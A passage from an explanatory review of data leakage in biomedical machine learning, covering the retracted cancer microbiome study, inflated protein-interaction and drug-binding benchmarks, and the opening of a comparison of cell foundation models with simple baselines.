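Oncotype DX measures the patient's own genes, but other researchers have tried to diagnose cancer from the DNA of microbes living inside tumours. Some microbes cause cancer, such as human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, and the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, which causes stomach cancer. *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova and colleagues, 2020), published in *Nature*, reported that most major types of cancer have their own microbial signature.

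The team, from Rob Knight's laboratory at the University of California San Diego, used data from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a US collection of DNA and RNA sequences from patients with 33 types of cancer. Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments, called reads, and pick up any microbial DNA in a sample along with the patient's. The team counted the reads from 1,993 microbial genera (groups of related species) in 17,625 samples, then trained one model per cancer to distinguish it from the others. It reported a distinctive microbial signature for 32 of the 33 cancers, and most of its models were 95% to 100% accurate. For 20 cancers, microbial DNA in the patient's blood was reportedly enough to tell them apart from the others.

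A model that looks for one cancer among 33 can easily reach high accuracy. Cancer of the adrenal cortex made up only 79 of the 17,625 samples, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 99.6% of the time. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023), in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure*, pointed out that after the strictest removal of contaminants, only five of the 33 models did significantly better than always answering "no".

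They also noticed that many models relied on microbes with no plausible connection to people. The most important feature for bladder cancer was a seaweed bacterium, for cervical cancer a grapevine virus, and for prostate cancer a microbe from hydrothermal vents. The adrenal model, one of the five that beat the empty answer, identified 96% of the adrenal cancers and correctly ruled out 99.8% of the other samples. Its most important feature, by a wide margin, was *Hepandensovirus*, which infects crustaceans.

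### Human DNA counted as bacteria

TCGA had already compared every read with a reference human genome. Poore and colleagues took the reads that did not match and passed them to Kraken, a program that labels a read by finding an exact match of at least 31 DNA letters in a database of known genomes. Their database held 59,974 microbial genomes and no human genome.

A read that doesn't match the human reference genome can still be human, because the matching is imperfect and the reference genomes of the time had gaps. *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) compared the unmatched reads from 1,255 samples with a complete human genome published in 2022 and found an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample, depending on the cancer type.

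These human reads were a problem mainly because some matched bacterial genomes in the database. Many of the database's bacterial genomes were unfinished drafts, and thousands of the drafts in public databases contain human DNA labeled as bacterial. The database included no human genome, so a human read that matched one of these mislabeled stretches could not be labeled correctly.

*Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (Ge, Lu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the human DNA misplaced in bacterial genomes usually consists of repeats, sequences that occur in many copies throughout the human genome. Reads from all the human copies can match a single copy in a bacterial genome, so one sample may yield tens or hundreds of thousands of false matches.

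For bladder cancer, the *Nature* paper reported an average of about 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per sample. Gihawi and colleagues recounted the same 156 samples with a cleaner database that included the human genome and found an average of 36. For *Mycobacterium*, the average fell from 411,000 to six.

They then traced the cause in a single tumour, for which the original count was 327,985 *Streptococcus* reads and theirs was one. They matched the tumour's leftover reads against a database of only *Streptococcus* genomes, including the drafts available in 2016, and got 1.4 million matches. About 98% of these also matched human DNA. When they added the human genome to the database, *Streptococcus* matches fell to about 10,800. Ge and colleagues later extended the recount to 4,550 samples and 25 types of cancer, and found that half of the original counts they compared were at least 56 times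 too high.

Inflated counts could help the models tell cancers apart only if some counts were inflated by a larger factor than others. The number of leftover human reads probably varied from batch to batch, because TCGA had compared samples with different versions of the human reference depending on when it processed them.

### An artificial value for each cancer

To remove batch effects, Poore and colleagues normalised the counts, putting them on a common scale and adjusting them for technical differences. A tool called Voom first converted the counts to logarithms. Zero has no logarithm, so tools of this kind add a small amount to every count, and a microbe that is absent from a sample still gets a value. A second tool, SNM, adjusted the values for technical variables such as the sequencing centre.

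*Hepandensovirus* shows what went wrong. In the raw data, 17,624 of the 17,625 samples had no reads from this virus, and the remaining one had two. All 79 adrenal cancers had zero. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 had the identical value 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples in the whole collection had a value that low or lower. Consider the rule "call it adrenal cancer if the value is 3.078874655 or less":

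- It finds 71 of the 79 adrenal cancers, or 90%.
- It wrongly flags 77 of the other 17,546 samples, or 0.4%.
- Of the 148 samples it flags, 48% are adrenal cancers, compared with 0.45% of the whole collection.

The values for a single virus that was not there are therefore nearly enough to identify adrenal cancer. In an early reply to their critics, Poore and colleagues argued that a difference of 0.006 in the normalised values was too small to matter. That would be true for a method that weighs features by size, but their models used decision trees, which split samples by whether a value is above or below a cut-off, so a gap of 0.006 works as well as a gap of six. The team had also copied the rare adrenal samples up to about 230 times to balance the groups during training, which exposed the models to the artificial value even more.

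To see how far the problem extended, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every raw count was zero. They then ran the original team's code on the normalised values for those zero counts. The typical model correctly identified 94% of the tumours of its target cancer type and correctly excluded 90% of the others. Of the 32 models, 14 did at least as well as the published versions.

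Gihawi and colleagues could not say exactly which step had failed. Aaron Thomason offered one possible explanation in a reader's comment on the website Retraction Watch. Thomason reran the published code and reported that it had marked 191 nearly empty genera for removal, but that 58 of them, including *Hepandensovirus*, remained in the final data.

Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, raised the best objection to this part of the critique. Both had also co-authored the original team's defence. They argued that a zero can become informative without any leakage, and they demonstrated it with a standard method, the centred log-ratio:

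value = ln(microbe's share of the sample ÷ geometric mean of all the shares in the sample)

The geometric mean is the average found by multiplying *n* numbers and taking the *n*th root, and it partly reflects how varied the microbes in a sample are. In their simulation it was typically 0.018 in one group of samples and 0.0009 in the other. They gave an absent microbe a nominal share of one in a million, so its value came to

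ln(0.000001 ÷ 0.018) ≈ −9.8 in the first group

ln(0.000001 ÷ 0.0009) ≈ −6.8 in the second

The absent microbe separates the groups perfectly because its value summarizes everything else in the sample, even though the method handles one sample at a time and never uses the diagnosis. When Austin and Korem applied the method to the four microbes that Gihawi and colleagues had used as examples, three, including *Hepandensovirus*, got different values in different groups. In *Reply to Austin and Korem*, Salzberg (2025) answered for the critics that this was a straw man, because they had never relied on that argument alone.

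Austin and Korem are right that predictive zeros do not prove leakage. But their argument does not show that the original result was valid, and they did not claim that it does. If the value given to a zero summarises the rest of the sample, it reflects counts that were mostly misidentified human DNA, a problem they left out of their analysis. The centred log-ratio also does not readily explain why 71 tumours shared one value to nine decimal places, since the mix of microbes would differ at least slightly between tumours.

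### The defence and the retraction

The original team defended its conclusion in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, *Oncogene*, 2024). The team found human sequence in only 583 of the 59,963 genomes it checked in its main database, about 1%, and removing all 145 affected genera made no clear difference to the models. It objected that the complete human genome did not exist when it did the original work, and that its critics had never examined the database itself, which was too large to post online. When the team repeated the analysis with its critics' methods, the models could still tell cancers apart.

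The 1% figure is compatible with enormous overcounts because one human repeat in one genome can match so many reads. The two explanations for the overcounts can also both be right. A false count requires both a leftover human read and a mislabelled sequence that it matches, so removing either one lowers the count. The team's later work, which removed human reads more thoroughly, reduced the share of TCGA reads classed as microbial from 2.5% to 0.08%. Both sides therefore accept that the original counts were far too high, but they disagree about whether a real signal remains.

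Sepich-Poore and colleagues also pointed out that they had checked the original result with a second program and database. In a simulation, this second method misclassified only about 0.003% of human reads as microbial. But the head and neck cancer samples that Gihawi and colleagues downloaded averaged about 775 million reads each, so even this low rate would produce about 23,000 false microbial reads per sample.

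Their strongest evidence shows that the high scores did not depend on normalisation. They had not given the normalisation software the cancer types, and when they analysed each of seven sequencing centres separately, models trained on the raw counts did as well as models trained on the normalised values. The scores might still have depended on where the samples came from because, as the team acknowledged, neither the sequencing centres nor the hospitals had an even mix of cancers.

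*The Landscape of Microbial Associations in Human Cancer* (Gihawi, Wood and colleagues, 2025) reports that the technical variables from the batch correction, without any microbial data, predicted cancer type with a median AUC of 0.975. Within single sequencing centres, the label for the hospital that supplied the tissue was enough to predict cancer type with a median AUC of 0.92. A model that detected a hospital's contaminants or its way of handling tissue could therefore score well without detecting anything about cancer. This does not prove that the models worked that way, but TCGA data are poorly suited to settling the question.

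*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024. According to the notice, which Retraction Watch reproduced, expert reviewers considered the criticisms and the response, and found that some findings were affected and "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction, but *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that they have not given up the broader claim.

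### Which microbes remain

Tumours from the UK's 100,000 Genomes Project provide a better test, because their data have much weaker batch effects, so analysts can do without batch correction. In a 2025 study of 8,908 of the project's patients, with 22 types of cancer, Gihawi and colleagues found that only colorectal tumours could be identified reliably from their microbes. The model's colorectal labels were correct 95% of the time, compared with 45% for oral cancer, 39% for cancers of the upper digestive tract and 18% for the median cancer.

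*Biodiversity and biogeography of the multi-kingdom cancer microbiome* (Dohlman, Mjelle and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,369 tumour genomes from the same project. The team first improved the removal of human reads. In a simulated sample that contained only human DNA, filtering with an older reference genome left 5 million human reads, and the team's method left none. But removing human reads does not remove real microbes that enter a sample from skin, chemicals or laboratory equipment. When the team mixed human and microbial DNA under sterile conditions, it still found skin microbes that it had not added.

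Contaminants of this kind tend to appear about equally often in every type of cancer, so Dohlman and colleagues removed the most evenly spread species. After that, the microbial signal consistently exceeded the background only in cancers of the mouth and throat, oesophagus, stomach, and colon and rectum, all places where microbes live in healthy people. The filter would also discard a microbe that really lived in every type of tumour, but such a microbe would not help distinguish one cancer from another.

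Other cancers showed few microbial signals. About 3% of skin cancers contained Merkel cell polyomavirus, a known cause of one rare skin cancer, and a few lung tumours contained bacteria that cause pneumonia. Prostate cancer may also prove to have a microbial signal. *Recovering anaerobic bacterial genomes in saliva, tumour and blood* (2026) describes an attempt to assemble bacterial genomes from patients' sequencing data, and some of these genomes appear nearly complete. Scattered human repeats could not produce a nearly complete bacterial genome, but bacteria that contaminated the sample could.

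*Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable recent evidence for microbial signatures in many cancers. It compared two corrected sets of TCGA counts, one from each side of the dispute. For at least 19 of 24 cancers, the counts in one set were more similar to the other set's counts for the same cancer than to its counts for different cancers. Ma and colleagues concluded that the signatures are biological. But both sets come from the same tissue samples, so contamination from a hospital or a sequencing centre would also appear in both.

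When Ma and colleagues checked both sets against clinical tests, the sets identified HPV well but did poorly on *H. pylori* in stomach cancer and hepatitis B virus in liver cancer. In nearly every cancer, the team often found no more links between microbes and the tumour's mix of cell types than in randomly shuffled data.

### How the error spread

Poore and Knight put their results online and described them, in *Diagnosing cancer by microbial signatures*, as an atlas for future cancer researchers. The start-up Micronoma was founded largely on the work, and other papers cited it 610 times before or around its retraction, according to Retraction Watch. More than a dozen teams reused the data in their own studies. One used the raw counts to compare the microbes in breast tumours from Asian, Black and white women. Another used the normalised values to build a 15-microbe signature for breast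 cancer survival, and its model included a microbe from deep-sea vents.

These teams could get a false result without making any mistake of their own. The normalised table they downloaded already contained the artificial values, so even if an analyst split the patients correctly, those values would be in both the training and test sets, and the test would not expose them. A second team using the same table may appear to confirm the result, so a dozen papers built on it are much weaker evidence than a dozen independent findings.

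The analyst would have had to go back to an earlier stage of the data to find the error. The second fault was visible in the raw counts, which were also public. Their *Hepandensovirus* column was almost all zeros. The first fault was already in those counts, so confirming it required matching the original reads again. An AI scientist given only the finished table could check it for implausible microbes but could not recover the true counts.

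Errors can also remain in processed data after the source is fixed. In 2022, a team that included Knight published a study of fungi in tumours, using some of the same processing methods. For one blood sample, it reported 54,641 reads from the skin fungus *Malassezia globosa*, where Ge and colleagues found four. Nearly all the false matches were to two pieces of human DNA in the published genome of the fungus. The US centre that maintains the database removed both pieces in December 2023, but this did not correct the tables researchers had already made from the old version. In the same study, most of the reads credited to another fungus, *Trichosporon asahii*, seem to have come from artificial DNA used in sequencing, a fragment of which had ended up in the fungus's published genome. *Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome* (2026) notes that the fungal team maintains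 its refined methods dealt with the earlier criticisms.

Some researchers who had reused the cancer data later retracted or corrected their papers. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin had used the normalised values in a 2022 *Nature Communications* paper that predicted patients' survival and response to drugs. After the *Nature* retraction, they repeated the work with an updated pipeline, could not reproduce their results, and withdrew the paper (*Retraction Note*, 2025). Pentimalli, Krstic-Demonacos and colleagues corrected a study of microbes and survival in mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, because it had relied on the retracted work (*Correction*, 2025). Ma and colleagues found in 2026 that other researchers had continued to use the early TCGA profiles.

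## How well do models predict protein interactions and drug binding once leakage is removed?

The cancer microbiome models learned from false counts, but models trained on accurate measurements can also get inflated scores if the test cases are too similar to the training cases. This similarity leakage is a particular problem in protein research. Evolution makes new proteins by copying and modifying old ones, so most proteins have relatives. Chemists similarly develop drugs by making many variants of a molecule that works.

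Some models predict whether two proteins bind to each other, usually from their sequences (the order of amino acids in each protein). Others predict how strongly a small molecule, such as a drug, binds to a protein, or where on the protein it binds. Good predictions would save a great deal of laboratory work. Humans have about 22,000 protein-coding genes, which makes about 241 million possible pairs of proteins, far too many to test by experiment.

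### Why a random split of pairs fails

A protein interaction dataset lists pairs of proteins, each labelled as interacting or not. A random split assigns each pair to either the training set or the test set, but the same protein can occur in many pairs. Suppose a protein in a test pair also occurs in five other pairs, and 80% of all pairs go into the training set. The protein will be missing from the training set only if all five other pairs land in the test set, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. Both proteins in a test pair will therefore almost always appear in the training set with other partners.

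Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, sorted the protein pairs in the test set into three classes. In class C1, both proteins occur in the training set. In C2 only one does, and in C3 neither does. All seven prediction methods they ran on yeast and human data performed significantly differently on the three classes.

More than 99% of the pairs in the random test sets belonged to C1. Among all possible human pairs, C1 accounted for only 19.2%, C2 for 49.2% and C3 for 31.6%. These shares imply that about 44% of human proteins had a well-confirmed interaction at the time, since the chance that both proteins in a random pair come from that group is 0.44², or about 19%. A standard test therefore mainly measured how well a method worked on the fifth of pairs in which both proteins also appeared in the training data.

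Park and Marcotte accepted that a random split may be fair if a researcher cares only about C1 pairs. For general use, they asked for a separate score for each class. Few researchers did this, and 12 years later almost all the datasets used to evaluate deep-learning methods for this task were still split randomly.

The classes are also based only on exact matches to training proteins. A C3 pair can still be easy to predict if both of its proteins have near-copies in the training set, so a strict test must exclude proteins similar to those in the training set as well as identical ones.

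### What the deep-learning methods had learned

By the early 2020s, deep-learning methods (neural networks with many layers) typically reported accuracies of 95% to 99% when predicting whether two proteins interact from their sequences alone. This was surprising because proteins bind through their three-dimensional shapes, which are hard to work out from a sequence. Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024), in *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, reviewed 32 methods and found source code for only 12. They got six deep-learning methods to work and tested them on seven popular datasets, two of yeast proteins and five of human proteins.

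There were three possible explanations for the high scores. The models might have found sequence patterns that determine whether two proteins fit together. They might have learned which proteins interact with many others. Or they might have matched the test proteins to related proteins in the training set and predicted the same interactions. Only the sequence patterns would help the models with unfamiliar proteins.

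A model can score well on the HUANG dataset by learning which proteins tend to interact. The dataset contains 6,690 pairs of human proteins, half of them interacting, and earlier papers reported a median accuracy of 98.4% on it. The interacting pairs come from experiments, in which a few "hub" proteins have many partners, while the non-interacting pairs come from a procedure that drew all proteins about equally often. Most proteins in HUANG therefore occur only in interacting pairs or only in non-interacting ones, so a model can predict an interaction whenever a pair includes a protein that always interacted in training.

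Bernett and colleagues estimated what this shortcut is worth. It settles 87% of the interacting test pairs and 86% of the non-interacting ones, or 86.5% overall, since the two groups are equal in size. If a model gets all of those right and guesses the other 13.5%, its accuracy is

0.865 + 0.135 × 0.5 = 0.9325

or about 93%, without any knowledge of how proteins bind. The same calculation gives 95.5% for a larger dataset called PAN. It gives about 73% for one whose creators had kept hub proteins out of the test set. In each case, most of the methods scored close to the estimate.

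The estimate is slightly generous because it assumes the shortcut never gives a wrong answer. A close match doesn't prove that the models used the shortcut, so Bernett and colleagues tested this directly. They randomly swapped partners among the interacting pairs in the training set, so that each protein kept roughly the same number of partners but the pairings were meaningless, and left the test set unchanged. Accuracy mostly fell only slightly, and the best result was still 97%, whereas a model that depended on real binding patterns should have dropped to chance.

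SPRINT, an older program that only looks for similar stretches of sequence, still did well on the largest datasets after the swap, even though it does not use the number of partners each protein has. Bernett and colleagues could not fully explain this.

Their last test removed both shortcuts. They divided the proteins of each species into two blocks, so that proteins in different blocks were as dissimilar as possible. They trained each method on pairs from one block and tested it on pairs from the other. Every method's performance fell to chance or close to it.

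The models failed because the proteins were unfamiliar, not because the division had roughly halved the training data. When Bernett and colleagues trained the methods on pairs with one protein in each block, a training set about the same size as the larger block's, performance on pairs within a block was excellent again.

Simple methods did about as well as deep learning on the larger datasets with random splits, using a fraction of the computation. Two of the six deep-learning methods did worse because they overfitted. Bernett and colleagues consider the predictions very accurate for proteins that are in the training data or resemble those that are. The methods they tested gave no useful predictions for little-studied proteins, where predictions would help most.

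Nogueira-Rodríguez, Glez-Peña and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more accurate and reliable evaluation*, found a milder form of the bias in a standard yeast dataset. Only 14% of its 2,497 proteins appeared exclusively in interacting pairs or exclusively in non-interacting pairs, but many others appeared mostly in one kind. The team scored the predictions separately for each protein, so a model gained little by predicting interactions for proteins that usually interact. Even with a random split, the per-protein score was about as low as the ordinary score on proteins absent from training.

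The non-interacting pairs can introduce other shortcuts. Few databases record which proteins fail to bind, so researchers usually generate these pairs themselves. Many choose proteins from different parts of the cell to avoid including a real interaction, but this lets a model score well by learning where proteins are located. *Protein Language Models are Accidental Taxonomists* (2025) describes a similar problem in datasets that cover several species. Interacting pairs nearly always come from a single species and random pairs often don't, so a model can score well by detecting whether both proteins come from the same species.

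### A plateau at 65%

Bernett and colleagues also released a new dataset of 274,500 pairs of human proteins, half of them interacting. Its training, validation and test portions share no proteins, and they split the data to make the portions as dissimilar as possible. The best of the six deep-learning methods reached 56% accuracy on it, where guessing gives 50%.

Several newer models have since reached about 65%. *Deep learning models for unbiased sequence-based PPI prediction* (Reim, Hartebrodt and colleagues, 2025) investigated where the improvement came from. The newer models all used ESM-2, a protein language model trained to predict hidden amino acids in millions of sequences. ESM-2 can turn any protein into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that summarises its sequence.

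Reim and colleagues supplied embeddings from the protein language model ESM-2 to seven models, ranging from a simple random forest (a collection of decision trees) to elaborate neural networks. The models' accuracies ranged from 57.5% to 64.5%. Two older designs that had performed at about chance on this dataset rose to about 63%. Trying at least 40 combinations of settings for most of the models brought no further gain, and most did worse with larger versions of ESM-2. Reim and colleagues concluded that the embeddings explain the improvement and that the design of the model matters little. They suspect that reliable prediction will need other information, such as protein structures. However, their evidence that accuracy has reached a limit comes mostly from ESM-2, and they mention another team that reached 68% by adding text about the proteins.

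An accuracy of 65% is also less useful than it sounds. The best model found 58% of the interacting pairs, and 67% of the pairs it flagged did interact. These figures imply that it also flagged about 28% of the non-interacting pairs. Half the pairs in the test set interact, but in a cell the great majority do not. With ten non-interacting pairs for every interacting one, the share of flagged pairs that really interact would be

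0.58 ÷ (0.58 + 10 × 0.28) ≈ 17%

compared with 9% for pairs picked at random. The real ratio is probably much less favourable than ten to one.

### Does pretraining leak?

ESM-2 may introduce leakage that no split of the interaction data can prevent. According to Nogueira-Rodríguez and colleagues, ESM-2 was trained on 45 million protein sequences and ProtBert, another protein language model, on 2.1 billion. These collections probably include most of the proteins in any test set, or close relatives of them. The training data did not label which proteins interact, but the language model may represent proteins it was trained on better than truly new ones.

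Researchers disagree about whether it counts as leakage when a language model's training data includes the test proteins. *TMbed* (2022), which describes a method for recognising proteins that sit in cell membranes, argues that it doesn't, because language models typically train on all the protein sequences known at the time. Their training data therefore includes most of the proteins that users later ask about, and the test matches the conditions of use. This argument is good for a protein whose sequence is known but whose function is not, but weaker for a protein that someone has just designed or one from a newly discovered virus. *Artificial Intelligence for Therapeutic Peptide Discovery and Development* (2026) is more cautious. It recommends that researchers disclose what the language model trained on, check that data for relatives of the test proteins, and be conservative about claims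 of generalisation if they can't rule out exposure.

*UDSMProt* (2020) measured a simpler version of the effect using evolutionary profiles, which record how often each amino acid occurs at each position in a family of related proteins. The model always scored slightly higher when the profiles came from a whole database, including the test proteins, than when they came from the training proteins alone. The task was to classify single proteins, so the result may not carry over to pairs of proteins or to much larger language models.

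The rise from near chance to 65% came with the switch to ESM-2, so some of it could be due to test proteins in ESM-2's pretraining data. To find out, researchers would have to pretrain a language model without the test proteins and their relatives and repeat the comparison. If the overlap did help, the figure for new proteins is below 65%.

### Drug binding: two sides to separate

A protein and a small molecule also form a pair, so information can leak from the training data into the test data through either one. Researchers have often guarded only against leakage through similar proteins. *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction* (Atabaigi Elmi, Joeres and Kalinina, 2026) examined four models that predict which molecules an enzyme acts on. (An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction.) The original papers had reported AUCs of about 0.96 to 0.97.

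All four models used the same dataset, whose creators had made sure that no test enzyme was more than 80% identical to a training enzyme. They had not separated the small molecules. The dataset has 12,010 enzymes but only 1,354 molecules, so the same molecules keep recurring with different enzymes. Atabaigi Elmi and colleagues retrained the four models on a series of splits:

| What the split keeps apart | AUC of the four models |
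|---|---|
| Similar enzymes, by the original method | 0.93–0.96 |
| Similar enzymes, in whole clusters | 0.88–0.91 |
| Identical molecules | 0.57–0.79 |
| Similar molecules | 0.55–0.56 |
| Similar enzymes and similar molecules | 0.52–0.55 |

The models predicted fairly well for unfamiliar enzymes but barely better than chance for unfamiliar molecules. On the strictest split, the most accurate model was right 72.8% of the time, slightly less than the 73.3% achieved by always answering "no". This split leaves less data because it discards any pair whose enzyme and molecule fall on different sides, but the loss of data does not explain the drop in performance. When Atabaigi Elmi and colleagues divided the same reduced data by the original method, the AUCs were between 0.89 and 0.94.

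A paper on one of these models could therefore accurately report that similar proteins were removed from the test set and still mislead readers about how well the model would handle a new drug.

### Predicting how tightly a drug binds

Most researchers who predict the strength of binding, known as affinity, train their models on the PDBbind database and test them on the CASF benchmark. PDBbind has about 19,400 complexes, each a protein with a small molecule bound to it and a measured affinity. The 2016 version of CASF has 285 complexes, which researchers leave out of the training data.

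*Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (Graber, Stockinger and colleagues, 2025) compared every CASF test complex with every training complex on the shape of the protein, the chemistry of the molecule, the molecule's position in the binding pocket (the hollow where it sits) and the measured affinity. By these criteria, 49% of the CASF complexes had a close match in the training data.

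One test of how much leakage can help used a program that learns nothing about chemistry. For each test complex, it finds the five most similar training complexes and averages their binding affinities. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the measured values, where 1 would be perfect, and its errors were comparable to those of some published deep-learning models. A version that ignored the proteins and compared only the small molecules reached a correlation of 0.707.

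Graber and colleagues then removed the 4% of training complexes that were too close to the test set and another 7.8% that largely duplicated one another. They called the result CleanSplit. They wanted to retrain the leading models on it, but most lacked usable code, training instructions or public data, so they retrained only two, Pafnucy and GenScore.

Affinity is measured on a logarithmic scale, so an error of one unit makes a prediction wrong by a factor of ten. Pafnucy's typical error rose from 1.05 units to 1.48, or from a factor of about 11 to about 30. GenScore's performance fell much less, and its final error was 1.36. The error of GEMS, the team's own new model, rose from 1.22 to 1.31. After training on CleanSplit, the correlations were 0.746 for Pafnucy, 0.780 for GenScore and 0.803 for GEMS.

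The program that averages the five nearest complexes fell to a correlation of 0.653. All three models did better than this on the cleaned data, so leakage had exaggerated their ability but did not account for all of it. A correlation of 0.653 is still high for a method that only looks up similar cases, because similar molecules often bind with similar strength and the filter did not remove every resemblance.

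The best evidence for GEMS comes from the 144 CASF complexes that never had a close match in PDBbind. On these, training on CleanSplit instead of the full data cut its error from 1.48 to 1.37, even though CleanSplit is smaller. Graber and colleagues suggest that near-duplicates in the training data encourage a model to memorise. GEMS also seems to use the protein. Without protein information, its error was 1.42 after training on the full data, better than several published models, but 1.57 after training on CleanSplit.

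GEMS's lead over the other two models is harder to interpret. GEMS at first did much worse on CASF after training on CleanSplit, and its developers then redesigned it substantially and added embeddings from language models. If they used CASF scores to guide those changes, GEMS had an advantage over Pafnucy and GenScore, whose designs were already fixed. The language models' pretraining data may also have included the test proteins.

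An AI scientist that followed the field's usual practice, training on the full PDBbind and testing on CASF, would inherit this inflation.

### Unfamiliar binding pockets

Some recent models predict a protein's structure and the position of a drug molecule on it together. The best known is AlphaFold 3, whose predecessor excelled in blind tests of protein structure prediction. In *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking*, Morehead, Giri and colleagues (2025) compared it with other deep-learning models and with a conventional method, in which one program looks for pockets in the protein and another fits the molecule into them. They counted a prediction as correct if the molecule was within 2 ångströms of its true position (an ångström is about the size of a hydrogen atom) and its chemistry was plausible.

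On 85 well-known complexes, most of which had been in the training data, AlphaFold 3 was correct 74% of the time. Its accuracy was 58% on 130 complexes from a newer benchmark and only 21% on 122 complexes chosen for their uncommon types of pocket. Researchers had deposited these 122 structures by 2019, so AlphaFold 3 may even have been trained on them. Morehead and colleagues think models of this kind have probably overfitted to the most common types of pocket.

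That may be part of the explanation, but the conventional method also did worse on each successive set, with success rates of 38%, 26% and 1%. The uncommon pockets are evidently harder for reasons that have little to do with what AlphaFold 3 had memorised. AlphaFold 3 remained far ahead of the conventional method, but a success rate of one in five means that someone developing a drug against an unusual target will need to check most predictions by experiment.

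### Splitting by similarity

The usual remedy is to group similar proteins or molecules and keep each group on one side of the split. *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* (2025) presents a tool that does this automatically for proteins, DNA, small molecules and pairs of them. It clusters the data, then assigns the clusters to minimize similarity between the training and test sets. Finding the best assignment is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so DataSAIL computes a good approximation.

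Its developers measure leakage as the similarity between items on different sides of a split, as a share of all the similarity in the dataset. If a random split puts 80% of the items in training, 10% in validation and 10% in the test set, the share of item pairs that straddle it is

1 − (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.34

and the score should be about the same. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2026), in *Addendum*, found scores of 0.31 to 0.35 for the random splits in MoleculeNet, a popular collection of chemistry benchmarks. Three of its other datasets have splits that keep molecules with the same core structure together, a common precaution. They scored 0.33 to 0.34, no better than random.

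On DataSAIL's measure of leakage, Bernett and colleagues' leakage-reduced protein dataset scored 0.364, while DataSAIL's split of the same data scored 0.047. The dataset's portions are more equal in size, so a random split would score about 0.56, which means the original split did remove some of the similarity. But the 65% plateau may still be partly due to leakage. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Bernett and colleagues also limited how similar any two proteins could be, whereas DataSAIL minimises total similarity, and a split can do well by one standard and badly by the other. DataSAIL's splits also don't always score lowest on its own measure. Joeres and colleagues report that the published split of PINDER, another dataset of protein interactions, scored 0.007, compared with 0.014 for DataSAIL's.

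Grouping can also leave individual pairs of close relatives split between the training and test sets. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, worked with 11,059 peptides (short chains of amino acids) and a model that predicts how well each one stops the growth of the bacterium *E. coli*. They first grouped the peptides with a standard clustering program set to a 50% identity limit. The program takes shortcuts to save time, so many test peptides still had a relative in the training set above that limit. Their own tool, Refnd, looks for all pairs above the limit, splits the data along the weakest connections and deletes any training peptide still linked to a test peptide.

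With a random split, a small neural network's predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the measured values. This fell to 0.58 with standard clustering and 0.51 with Refnd, although Lavertu and colleagues used equally large training sets for all three. A simple linear model's correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.55 to 0.52. Removing the leakage eliminated the neural network's advantage over the linear model, as it had for complex models in most of the faulty civil war papers.

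Strict splitting loses data. Refnd discarded about a fifth of the peptides, and any split that separates both proteins and molecules has to drop pairs whose protein and molecule fall on different sides. The result depends on how the researcher defines similarity. Graber and colleagues give the example of two proteins that share only 53% of their sequence but have identical binding pockets. According to *Revealing Data Leakage in Protein Interaction Benchmarks* (2024), splitting protein complexes by sequence leaves major leakage for similar reasons, and it is better to compare the 3D surfaces where the proteins touch.

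A stricter split tends to give a lower score, but that score is not always a more accurate estimate of how well the model will do in practice. A company that wants to improve a peptide it already sells needs to know how well a model predicts close variants, and a test on unrelated families would underestimate the model for that purpose. Lavertu and colleagues recommend sampling the molecules the model will be used on and measuring how similar each one is to its nearest neighbour in the training data. The split's similarity limit is then set so that the test molecules are about as similar to the training data as the sampled ones.

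## Do large models of the cell predict the effects of gene changes better than simple baselines?

A cleaner split lowers a score that leakage has inflated, but even an accurate score can mislead if researchers compare the model with too weak a baseline or choose an error measure that rewards the wrong thing. Both problems come up in a dispute over models that predict how a cell responds when researchers switch one of its genes on or off.

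### Predicting the effect of a gene change

Changing the activity of one gene can alter the activity of many others. Researchers measure this with an experiment called Perturb-seq. They use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable, weaken or boost a chosen gene in each cell, then count the RNA molecules from every gene in that cell. Typically more than 90% of the counts are zero, so analysts average all the cells that received the same change. The model's task is to predict this average without the experiment. It may also have to predict the effect of changing two genes at once, because laboratories have tested very few of the possible pairs.

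For this task, several teams used foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Two of these, scGPT and scFoundation, learned from RNA measurements of millions of mostly unaltered cells. Their makers reported that, after further training on Perturb-seq data, the models could predict the effects of gene changes, even for genes that were not changed in the training data. Roohani, Huang and Leskovec (2024), in *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, made similar claims for a more specialised deep-learning model. GEARS uses a catalogue of gene functions to extrapolate from genes changed in its training data to other genes with similar roles.

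### Adding two effects together

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven models with deliberately simple methods. They tested scGPT, scFoundation, GEARS and CPA, and adapted three foundation models that were not designed for the task: scBERT, Geneformer and UCE. They asked the models' developers to review the benchmark code to avoid handicapping any model by misusing it.

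Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues first tested the models on leukaemia cells in which an earlier team had boosted 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all 100 single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of boosting the other 62 pairs. The researchers ran the test five times, with a different random half of the pairs for training each time.

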